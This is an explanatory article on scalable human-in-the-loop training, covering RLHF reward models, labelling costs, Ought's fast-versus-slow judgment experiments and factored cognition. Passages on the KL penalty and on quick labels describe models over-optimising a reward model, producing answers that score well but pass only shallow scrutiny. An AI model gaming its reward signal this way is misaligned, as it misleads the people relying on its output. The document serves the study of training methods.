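# Scalable human-in-the-loop training: labelling tasks that cost too much to judge directly

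## Why some tasks cost too much to label

Human-in-the-loop training uses people's judgments to teach a machine-learning model what to produce. A person writes an example answer, chooses the better of two answers, or gives a score or a verdict. Each of these is a label, and an algorithm uses the labels to adjust the model. AI companies use such methods to turn a language model, which at first only continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The methods are practical when a label takes seconds or minutes. But for some of the tasks where people most want help, such as checking a long argument or weighing a medical decision, a careful judgment takes hours, which makes a large dataset too expensive. Scalable human-in-the-loop training is the attempt to get usable labels for those tasks at a lower price.

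### How a judgment becomes a training signal

A model can learn a task only from a training signal, some measure of which outputs are better. Sometimes a program can compute this signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the examples of counting the score in a game of Go and checking whether a set of numbers is in order. Most real tasks have no such program, so a person has to do the task for the model to copy, or judge the model's attempts.

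A demonstration is an example of the task done by a person. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, collected demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, and trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This was the first stage in building InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of imitation, which is that the training objective does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. Imitation also requires a person who can do the task well, and people can often recognise good work that they could not produce.

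Comparing outputs can take less effort than scoring them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparing easier in some domains, and the comparisons were equally useful for training. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. With text, one reading can yield several comparisons. Ouyang's team had labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons.

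Even at a few seconds each, nobody can judge everything a model does in training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for each attempt, may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the human choices and let it hand out the rewards. This is the reward model. For language, it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is the logistic function, σ, of the difference between their scores:

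$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other. Training consists of adjusting the reward model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable. For each comparison the algorithm computes a loss,

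$$-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

and changes the model to make the average loss smaller. If the chosen answer was already three points ahead, the loss is about 0.05 and little changes. If it was three points behind, the loss is about 3.05 and the correction is large. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written summaries scored zero on average. People also make slips. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip.

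The last stage is reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One addition is essential in practice, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used to train models to summarise Reddit posts, the full reward for answer y to prompt x is

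$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

π is the probability a model gives the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. The penalty stops the model from repeating a few stock answers and keeps its output close to the kind of text that people compared, the only kind on which there is reason to trust the reward model.

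When the team weakened the penalty step by step, labellers at first liked the summaries better. With further optimisation the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A reward model thus captures its labellers' preferences imperfectly. The usual fix is to collect new comparisons of the new model's answers, so labelling has to continue after the first batch.

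The method can still work very well. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts for which no human wrote or ranked answers.

### What a label costs

RLHF reduces the number of labels a team needs but not the cost of each one, and the published successes all used cheap labels. The experiments with robots and Atari games took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time in total. The summarisation dataset holds 64,832 comparisons, and its training set took thousands of labeller hours, or minutes per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues listed this expense among the limitations of their work.

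Some tasks need much slower judgments. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), a report from Oxford and Ought, gives the hypothetical example of a student who wants recommendations for video lectures that are accurate as well as popular. A lecture can seem useful at first glance but be full of errors, and finding them might take five hours of fact-checking, as much human time as the longest of the 2017 experiments used. At that rate, 10,000 labels would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work at roughly 2,000 hours a year, and the dataset would still be small by the standards of the field. The 64,832 summary comparisons would have taken about 160 working years.

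A team could collect fewer labels, and some evidence suggests its model would keep much of its accuracy. Stiennon et al. trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by only about 1.1%. At five hours a label, however, even the smallest of these datasets would take 40,000 hours to label. Single labels are also noisy, which is a reason to collect more of them. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and researchers comparing summaries agreed at about the same rate. Anyone who wants to rely on individual verdicts therefore has to pay several people for each one.

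Five hours is an invented figure, but measurements on professional work give real figures of this order. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected tasks from practitioners in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and some take weeks. On a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts graded the models' work by comparing it blind with a human professional's, and each comparison took over an hour. Each model produced three samples per task and three experts graded each sample, which makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. If every comparison takes a separate hour, testing one model once takes about a working year of expert time, and training one would take far more.

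The experts in that study agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. They published it because human grading is expensive, but they do not consider it a full substitute.

Newer collections of tasks are more demanding. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 further professional tasks that take experts a median of 4.0 hours, against 2.34 hours for the public GDPval tasks. They come with a median of six reference files instead of one. These times are for doing the work rather than judging it, but a careful judge has to read the same files.

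### Slow judges and unqualified judges

A team may be unable to get labels for two reasons, and it should know which one applies before it chooses a remedy. In some cases, the judge could reach a sound verdict if someone paid for the hours. This is true of a student checking a lecture, or a doctor who needs to do a thorough examination before giving advice. In other cases, the judge lacks the knowledge to decide, and spending more time on the same answer doesn't supply it. OpenAI gives two examples of tasks too complicated for a person to perform or judge: designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of a large computer network's security.

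When a judge is slow but qualified, a team can collect a small number of careful verdicts as gold labels and measure how often a cheaper method reproduces them. An unqualified judge cannot provide those gold labels. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not mistakes that the labellers share. The reward model then learns to favour what looks right to people who cannot tell whether it is, and reinforcement learning produces more of it. Agreement between labellers does not rule out shared mistakes, since two people who lack the same piece of knowledge may well agree.

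Stiennon and colleagues discuss a mild case from earlier work on training language models from human feedback, in which the labellers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. For their own project, Stiennon's team wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave the labellers regular feedback, and the labellers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time. Instruction can therefore make up for some lack of qualification. It worked here because the researchers could judge a short summary themselves and see that something was wrong.

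The obvious answer is to hire experts where they exist, as the GDPval team did, but this replaces an unqualified judge with a slow and expensive one. The line between unqualified and slow judges is also blurry. Evans and colleagues count research, experiments and discussion with other people as part of a slow judgment, so a layperson who studies a subject for a year before answering would be slow rather than unqualified. For planning, a small trial is more useful than this definition. A team can give a few judges several times the usual hours and see whether their verdicts move towards those of a recognised expert. If they do not, paying for more time will not help.

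### Ways to cheaper labels

Researchers have proposed three main solutions. The first is for tasks that people can judge, but only slowly. People give many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and a model learns to predict the slow judgments from both. The second, decomposition, splits a task, or the work of judging it, into pieces that a person can manage. Ought calls complex thinking done this way factored cognition. The third, amplification, gives the judge the help of several copies of a partly trained model. In iterated amplification, each newly trained model then helps to label the next round.

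Only decomposition and amplification help an unqualified judge much. As OpenAI describes them, they require that a person who cannot do or judge the whole task can still identify its smaller parts and do the smallest ones unaided. It is unclear how many real tasks meet this condition.

Ought, a non-profit research lab, worked on all three. It wanted to build systems that help people evaluate work too complex for them to judge directly. According to Open Philanthropy, Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded it; 80,000 Hours' *Jungwon Byun* names Byun as a co-founder from 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists grants of $525,000 in 2018, $1,000,000 in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on comparisons, gave $900,000 in the funding round that Ought (2020) announced. The lab's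 best-known product was Elicit, a tool that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, sold its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. Elicit confirms this and reports $9 million in seed funding. Ought kept an equity stake and expected to do very little for the next few years.

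## Collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones

Alongside its work on decomposition, Ought tried a simpler way to reduce the number of slow judgments needed. A person who needs hours to reach a careful judgment can usually guess within a minute, and the guess carries some information about what the careful judgment will be. Ought and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute collected quick guesses and slower judgments from the same people, then tested whether an algorithm trained mostly on the guesses could predict the slow judgments.

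Evans and colleagues, who reported the results in 2018, expected quick guesses to substitute well for slow judgments on questions a person finds very easy or very hard. The first answer to a very easy question is already the final one, while extra time on a very hard question changes little and the person stays near 50%. An algorithm that learns to recognise such cases can predict slow judgments reasonably well from quick ones. According to Ought's web page for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the guesses can serve as noisy labels or as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a model from overfitting a small set of slow labels. Ought also regarded the project as practice for distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce a slower process.

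### Two tasks against the clock

The researchers had to make their own dataset. Existing collections of film reviews, court verdicts and referees' scores for academic papers contain slow judgments but no first impressions to compare them with. They also don't record how much effort each judgment took, so a referee's score might reflect ten minutes of reading or two hours.

In the first task, Fermi comparisons, people judged which of two quantities was larger, using mental arithmetic and general knowledge. They were not allowed to look anything up. One question was whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. A harder one was whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the smaller angle between the hands of a clock at 1.45 is below 15 million. In the second task, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The correct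 answers came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. In both tasks, people answered with a probability and aimed to minimise the squared difference between that probability and the truth.

Each person judged each question three times. For a Fermi comparison, they had 15 seconds to make a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it, and another 180 seconds to reach the slow judgment. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

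The participants were volunteers, recruited through social media, who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The team had run a pilot on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, but found it hard to design a payment scheme that rewarded honest effort. Paid workers could answer 50% every time, or look up the Fermi answers.

The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments, a third of them slow, from 619 people on 2,379 questions. The political data contain 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 statements. Coverage is thin, as the median participant answered five questions in each task and each Fermi question has slow judgments from only 2.6 people on average. The data and code are public in the *Predicting Slow Judgments* repository.

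### Predicting the slow verdict

The algorithms had to predict what a particular person would say at the end of the slow period, whether or not that person was right. The researchers chose this target because many slow judgments in real life, such as how useful a lecture is to a student, have no objectively correct answer. If h(x, u) is the slow judgment of person u on question x, ĥ(x, u) is the algorithm's prediction, and T is the set of question-person pairs held back for testing, the error is

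$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,u)\in T}\left[h(x,u)-\hat{h}(x,u)\right]^2$$

A prediction of 70% for someone who settles on 90% adds 0.04 to the sum.

Every participant had given all three judgments, so the researchers imitated a cheaper dataset by deleting labels from the training set, a step they call masking. Under light masking, 60% of question-person pairs kept only the fast judgment, 30% kept the fast and medium ones, and 10% kept all three. Under heavy masking, the shares were 90%, 7% and 3%. For the Fermi data, 3% is fewer than 190 slow judgments.

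Several of the algorithms came from collaborative filtering, a technique used to recommend films. It predicts one person's rating from the ratings of similar people. K-nearest-neighbours (KNN) finds the most similar raters directly. Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes each rater and each question by a short list of numbers and predicts from how well the lists match. Two neural networks learned similar descriptions and predicted how a judgment would change over time, though one of them could predict only straight-line changes. Hierarchical linear regression, a simpler method, pooled everybody's judgments of a question, regardless of who made them, and fitted a straight line to them over time.

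For comparison, two predictors used the correct answer. The "clairvoyant" predictor predicted that everyone would state it with full confidence. The "clairvoyant mean" predictor predicted the average probability that people gave to true statements or to false ones, depending on which the statement was. The table shows each method's mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Fermi, all labels | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Political, all labels | Political, light | Political, heavy |
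|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| KNN | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural network | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
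| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Predicting that people would be certain of the correct answer was much less accurate than predicting 50% every time, because people hedge. On the Fermi questions with all labels, hierarchical regression beat the clairvoyant mean. Other people's judgments of a question predicted someone's slow judgment better than the correct answer did.

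### Three-fifths of the gain for a tenth of the time

In the Fermi columns, always guessing 50% gives an error of 0.138. Hierarchical regression reduced this to 0.098 with all labels and to 0.114 under heavy masking, which removed 97% of the slow labels. As a rough estimate, it kept 60% of its improvement (0.024 of 0.040) without those labels. SVD did slightly better under heavy masking, at 0.112.

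A person who uses all the time allowed spends 15 seconds on a fast judgment, 75 seconds in total by the end of the medium period and 255 seconds by the end of the slow one. The average cost per question under heavy masking is therefore

$$0.90 \times 15 + 0.07 \times 75 + 0.03 \times 255 \approx 26 \text{ seconds}$$

instead of 255. Light masking costs 57 seconds and keeps about 78% of the gain. On the political statements, heavy masking cuts the cost from 480 seconds to about 50 and keeps roughly 70% of the gain, but there was little gain to keep: the best method with all labels reduced the error only from 0.137 to 0.123.

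These figures probably overstate the method's benefits. Participants could stop before the time limit, and Evans reports in *Predicting Slow Judgment* that people in the pilot mostly used far less than the time available, so the real saving may be much smaller than tenfold. The researchers also drew the test set at random from the whole dataset, so the same people and questions appear in training. They removed a person's own medium judgment of a test question from the training data, and the fast one in 80% of cases, but left in other people's judgments of that question. The table also doesn't include a training set of the same cost made up entirely of slow judgments, which is the comparison a team with a fixed budget most needs. SVD did marginally better with heavy masking than with light, so small differences mean little.

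A more serious limitation for training a language model is that the most accurate methods did not use the text of the question, so they need human judgments of every new item. A reward model has to score thousands of answers that nobody has looked at.

### Why the authors wrote the dataset off

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably not a good way to test the problem. They gave three reasons, each with advice for future attempts.

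Fast and slow judgments were too similar to leave an algorithm much to predict beyond the first guess. Slow ones were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped. The team recommends a task that needs more thought and research, and where each additional bit of work improves the answer a little. If extra effort rarely improves the answer, participants won't make the effort without a large reward.

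Differences between people were hard to tell from noise. The team ranked the Fermi participants by their results on one half of the data, checked the ranking on the other half, and could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. Collaborative filtering depends on such differences, which is partly why the neural networks did poorly. Many more judgments per person, practice questions and less ambiguous wording would help. Richer answers would help too, because you can learn little about a person from a probability between 60% and 100% on a true-or-false question. You can learn more from a number on a wide scale or a written review, but these are harder to model. The team began a third task with richer answers, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but could not get enough volunteers.

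The algorithms could not make use of the content of the questions. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and when the team tried language models on the text, the models overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples. The team suggests collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments, or choosing a task on which an already trained language model does well. It also proposes recording how people deliberate, for example their web searches, so that a model can learn from the process as well as the verdict.

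Ought (2018) reviewed the project in similar terms. Two team members tried to predict the slow judgments by hand from the training data and did about as well as the simple models, which suggests that the algorithms had not missed an obvious pattern. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, had spent about 400 hours on the project for what Ought considered little scientific gain. Ought still thought the problem was important but put further work on hold until it could use data from its own experiments on factored cognition.

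The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the approach works on tasks that take hours. Its slow judgments took at most eight minutes, and its third difficulty reflects the language models of 2018.

### How to divide a labelling budget

The pilot had made the comparison missing from the 2018 table. Evans kept the total cost of human work constant and compared a training set made up mostly of the quickest judgments with one that mixed quick and slower judgments more evenly. He concluded that paying for some time to calculate or do research helped the models, but the evidence is weak because the pilot used only 500 questions per task.

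Mallen and Belrose (2024) ran a larger test in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They set the price of a correct label at one unit and an unreliable one at a tenth of a unit. The unreliable labels came from a small language model, which stood in for a hasty judge. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, to answer yes-or-no questions about language and common sense, first on the unreliable labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix of the two at each budget.

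With a budget of 65 units, buying only cheap labels worked best and gave 70% accuracy. With 257 units, the best mix was about nine cheap labels to each good one, which split the money roughly in half and raised accuracy to 77%. With 1,025 units, only about three in ten labels in the best mix were cheap, making up less than 5% of the spending, and accuracy was 82%. With 4,097 units, buying only good labels worked best, and accuracy reached 87%. Cheap labels improve a model quickly at first and then stop helping, after which the money is better spent on good ones.

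The best division also depends on the model. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, either 256 or 1,024 good labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but neither number reliably did so for the much smaller Llama-3 8B. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, reached 92% accuracy with about ten good labels. Mallen and Belrose treat this as weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels. If it holds for today's models, a few careful judgments will achieve more than they did in 2018, at least on tasks where training only has to bring out knowledge the model already has. Mallen and Belrose question how closely their tasks resemble the ones that challenge human experts.

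They also tried using the good labels on the examples where the partly trained model was least sure, meaning its prediction was closest to 50%. With a budget of 257 units, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error, and it did not raise accuracy at the larger budgets. This method also delays the careful labellers, who cannot start until the first round of training has finished.

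### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

A judgment can also be quick because it answers an easier question. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be sure that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such verdicts, called complementary labels, to measure a model's accuracy when no single expert can supply the right answers.

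The method needs a question with K possible answers and one specialist for each. The team picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A yes gives an ordinary label. A no rules out one option. Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of ruled-out cases in which the model picked the very option that the specialist excluded. A correct model answer never matches the excluded option. A wrong one, which occurs with probability 1 − A, is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have excluded any of them. Therefore

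$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad A = 1-(K-1)\,q$$

If there are four options and a model picks the excluded one in 5% of cases, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%.

The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the excluded one. Choosing the specialist at random guarantees this. A hospital would be tempted to send each case to the most plausible department instead, which would bias the result. Suppose that whenever the model was wrong, the case went to the specialist for the option it had chosen. The same model would then pick the excluded option in 15% of cases, and the formula would give an accuracy of 55%. Yin and colleagues also mention biased or unsure experts and overlapping fields, and researchers have developed variants of the method for these cases.

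A no contains less information than a correct answer, so a team needs more of them. To estimate accuracy as precisely as n ordinary labels would, it needs

$$n\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

complementary ones. With four options and a model that is right 80% of the time, that is 3.5 for each ordinary label. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71. A specialist still has to read the case each time, so the saving is in the breadth of expertise required and not necessarily in hours.

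Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on standard multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly with OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano. When they used enough complementary labels to match the precision of a few hundred ordinary ones, the estimates were between two and just over four percentage points away from the accuracy measured with all the correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the estimate was 75.7% and the measured accuracy was 78.0%. Combining both types of label, with more weight on the more precise estimate, reduced the error to within one point in four of the five tests. In the fifth, GPQA, a small set of hard science questions, the combined estimate was more than five points too high, and the estimate from ordinary labels alone was nearly as far off. The method did badly on 496 Japanese financial reports sorted into 16 industries. The accuracy estimate was 10.8% from complementary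 labels and 19.4% from ordinary ones, and results varied widely between runs.

The researchers also used complementary labels as a training signal without adjusting a model's weights. They had two automated systems search for better ways to chain language-model calls together, and scored each candidate by how often it avoided the excluded options. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. The researchers ran the search with two versions of the score and reported whichever did better, which favours their method somewhat. No specialists took part in any of these experiments. The researchers generated the complementary labels from known answers, so it is still unclear how reliably a real cardiologist would rule out wrong options.

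The method also requires a list of possible answers, which an essay or a research plan doesn't have. For some open-ended problems, people can make one. When software fails, for instance, they can list its components, and the engineers responsible for each component can confirm that the fault is not in their part.

### Reward models that deliberate only when unsure

Reward models can also judge quickly or slowly. The usual reward model computes a score in one step. Newer ones write out their reasoning about the two answers being compared before giving a verdict, which is more accurate on difficult cases but takes far more computation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a single model to do both.

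The model reads a question with two answers, A and B, and immediately produces a probability for each. It keeps this fast verdict unless the gap between A and B is small and a noticeable share of the probability has gone to other words, in which case it switches to a slow mode and reasons before judging. The threshold for each condition is the average value over the training examples that the fast mode judged correctly. The slow mode was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a reply in the wrong format.

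The version with 8 billion parameters averaged 77.6 across three reward-model benchmarks in fast mode and 84.2 when it always reasoned. The hybrid of the two modes averaged 84.3 and generated 22.5% less text than always reasoning. A fast verdict took about 0.12 seconds and a slow one took about 27 seconds.

The saving was smallest on the hardest cases. It was 39% on RewardBench, the easiest of the three benchmarks, and 6% on JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness in difficult problems. A team working on five-hour tasks should expect a saving closer to 6%. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the fast verdict in 26% of cases but replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in another 18%.

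This saves computing time, not human time, since the model learned from 20,000 existing comparisons. A team could use the same confidence test to decide which cases to send to a person, but it would face the test's main weakness, that a model can be confident and wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model settled 5,687 of 14,632 cases without reasoning and got 214 of them wrong. Reasoning would have corrected 64 of those errors.

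### When quick labels mislead

Quick labels are useful as long as their errors are random. Suppose each quick judge has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority of 101 judges will then be right about 98% of the time. But if the question is counter-intuitive and each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and collecting more quick labels will make the wrong answer look more certain.

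Evans and colleagues found questions of this sort in both of their tasks, along with many that nearly everyone got right. Always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25 against the truth, so a higher average error means that people leaned confidently towards the wrong answer. Training on a mix of quick and slow labels can correct for these misleading questions only if the slow labels cover enough of them and the model can learn what they have in common. The Fermi task had fewer than 190 slow judgments for 2,379 questions, so most questions had none.

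A few extra minutes may not fix the error either. In the pilot, participants judged 56% of political statements correctly in the shortest period and 65% in the longest. But their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, and their squared error tended to rise. Even the best fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

Reinforcement learning makes systematic errors more harmful. If the reward model's scores reflect 30-second impressions, the language model will learn to write answers that pass 30 seconds of scrutiny. Evans warned in the pilot that a system that optimises quick signals may at first do well by the standard of slow judgment but will ultimately diverge from it. The fresh labels a team collects during training therefore have to include some slow judgments.

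## Splitting a task into pieces that a person can do

Quick labels can stand in for slow ones only if somebody could eventually make the slow judgment. In decomposition, one person splits the task and others do the pieces, so nobody has to spend hours on it or understand all of it. Ought started with the most direct version, factored generation, in which people combine the results into an answer.

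Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. There are some questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could answer many more if, during those 15 minutes, you could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself with the same abilities and motivation. Each copy has 15 minutes by its own clock, but you get its reply instantly. Each copy could then have 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

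The factored cognition hypothesis is that people could do almost any difficult thinking in this way. Andreas Stuhlmüller presented it in a series of talks in spring 2018 as two open questions: whether a tree of short tasks could solve essentially all important problems as well as one person working for a long time, and whether a big enough tree could do better than any other systematic way of solving problems.

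### What each worker sees

In Stuhlmüller's design, each question has its own workspace, where one worker can write notes, ask subquestions and send back an answer. Every subquestion opens a new workspace for a different worker, who sees that question but not the rest of the tree. Each workspace also has a budget, which the worker divides among the subquestions, and this limits the size of the tree. Questions and answers can contain pointers, which are links to longer texts that a worker opens only when necessary. Pointers let a worker ask why a character in a novel crashed the car without including the whole novel in the question.

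Each worker has only 15 minutes and knows nothing about the other workspaces, so that the record of the workspaces contains nearly everything that went into the answer. A model can then learn to imitate the recorded steps, which it couldn't observe if one person had worked out the answer in their head over a month.

One of Ought's example questions was how many cells an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog less than a centimetre long, has. Ought split it into the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell. The table splits these further into questions whose answers a person can look up, using round figures for illustration.

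| Worker | Question | Subquestions go to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*? | 2 and 4 | 48 ÷ 0.000008 = 6 million |
| 2 | What is the volume of an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*? | 3 | 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 mm³ |
| 3 | What are the length, width and height of this frog? | nobody | 8 mm, 3 mm, 2 mm |
| 4 | What is the volume of one of this frog's cells? | 5 | 0.02³ = 0.000008 mm³ |
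| 5 | How wide is a typical animal cell? | nobody | 0.02 mm |

Only the first worker knows that the aim is to count cells. If the fifth worker gives a width that is twice too large, the final answer will be one eighth of the correct number, and the first worker, who receives only two volumes, may not notice.

A sum like this is easy to split. Stuhlmüller pointed out that workers could in principle carry out any algorithm this way, but it is unclear whether people working in short, isolated turns could come up with the right one. He considered problems that depend on slow learning especially difficult. A student who reaches an exercise halfway through a maths textbook has absorbed concepts from the earlier chapters, whereas workers taking short turns would have to write all of that knowledge down.

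### Choosing how to split

A team first has to decide who or what will split the task. A fixed rule takes the least effort to apply. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used one for each of five algorithmic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. For 20 shuffles, the first subquestion is where the item is after ten, and the second is where an item in that position goes after another ten. A rule is consistent, but somebody has to know the algorithm already. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments give no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

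For those tasks, a person can choose the subquestions. The same paper sketches how someone might compare two designs for a public transit system. They would ask about usefulness, cost and risks, then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and estimate the cost of construction from similar projects. Whoever combines the answers has to make value judgments, such as how much to pay for a more reliable service, and a model could learn these values from the person's decisions. But the sketch doesn't get close to pieces that a person could do in 15 minutes. For example, one of its lowest-level items is to identify the social consequences of the system.

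A model can also do the splitting once it has enough human examples to learn from, and the cost per question is then small. Whether a person or a model splits the task, they can start by asking which method to use. Stuhlmüller suggested a first subquestion like "What approach should we take?" and a second that applies the answer. Spending more of the budget on the first subquestion could lead to an entirely different split.

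The next choice is how much context to pass on with each piece. Short messages are easier for a model to imitate, and Stuhlmüller thought they would also reduce some security risks in the long run, but longer ones are more likely to include what the next worker needs. He expected the best length to be somewhat more than the one or two sentences in his examples. Workers don't always need the full context. Christiano and colleagues note that a person may be able to split a question about a hundred-page design document without reading all of it, and then look up small parts as needed.

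The last choice is when to stop splitting. A piece is small enough when a worker can do it reliably in the time allowed, and splitting it further only adds chances for mistakes. Suppose workers do each piece correctly 99% of the time, independently, and a single mistake ruins the answer. A tree of 21 pieces will then be right 81% of the time, but a tree of 1,365 pieces only about once in a million. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, which tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, found more mistakes as the problems became more deeply nested. Mistakes can matter less on other questions, because some pieces hardly affect the conclusion. A team can also have several people do the same piece and take a vote, but then it pays for each piece several times.

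### What a tree costs

If every question leads to b subquestions and the splitting continues for d levels, the number of tasks is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

Splitting the five-hour check of a video lecture into four subquestions at each of five levels would produce 1,365 tasks. At five minutes each, they would take about 114 hours, almost 23 times as long as the original check. People who couldn't have done the whole check might now be able to do the work, but splitting alone doesn't save any time.

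The saving has to come from models doing most of the tasks, and their share has to grow as the tree grows. If a model did 90% of the 1,365 tasks, people would still have 137 left, which is more than 11 hours of work. To get below five hours, people would have to do fewer than 60 tasks, or 4.4%. If the question needed one more level of splitting, the tree would grow to 5,461 tasks, and 10% of those would take over 45 hours. Reusing saved answers helps if the same subquestions keep coming up.

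Stuhlmüller concluded that models have to replace entire branches. If a trained model can directly answer the four top-level subquestions, nobody has to do the 1,360 tasks below them, and the person is left with one five-minute task. People then need to label only a sample of steps from many different questions to teach the model how to split questions and combine the answers.

Christiano and colleagues' system gives some idea of how large that sample might be. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting rule, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. At five minutes each, a person would have taken 2,000 hours to do 24,000 splits, compared with 50,000 hours to produce 10,000 labels at five hours each. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need far more examples than their puzzles did, because the splits are harder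 to learn, but they still expect learning to split a task to be easier than learning to do it.

### Ought's experiments with people

By July 2018, Ought had built two prototypes: Mosaic, a web app for creating trees of questions and answers, and Patchwork, a command-line program designed for several users and for automation. It had tested splitting tasks only informally, with one person doing a whole tree. Someone working alone remembers the original question, so Ought could not learn from these trials how much harder the work becomes when each person sees only their own piece. It planned to test this with about five participants.

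Organising this took longer than expected. Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018) reports that assigning work by hand was difficult, and that experiments with several users became practical only after the team automated the assignment. Workers could now pass part of their time budget to a subquestion, and a limit on the characters entering and leaving each workspace pushed them to keep the pieces small. Ought also added "oracles", which answered questions that clearly could be split, so that participants didn't spend time on trees of subquestions that would teach the researchers little.

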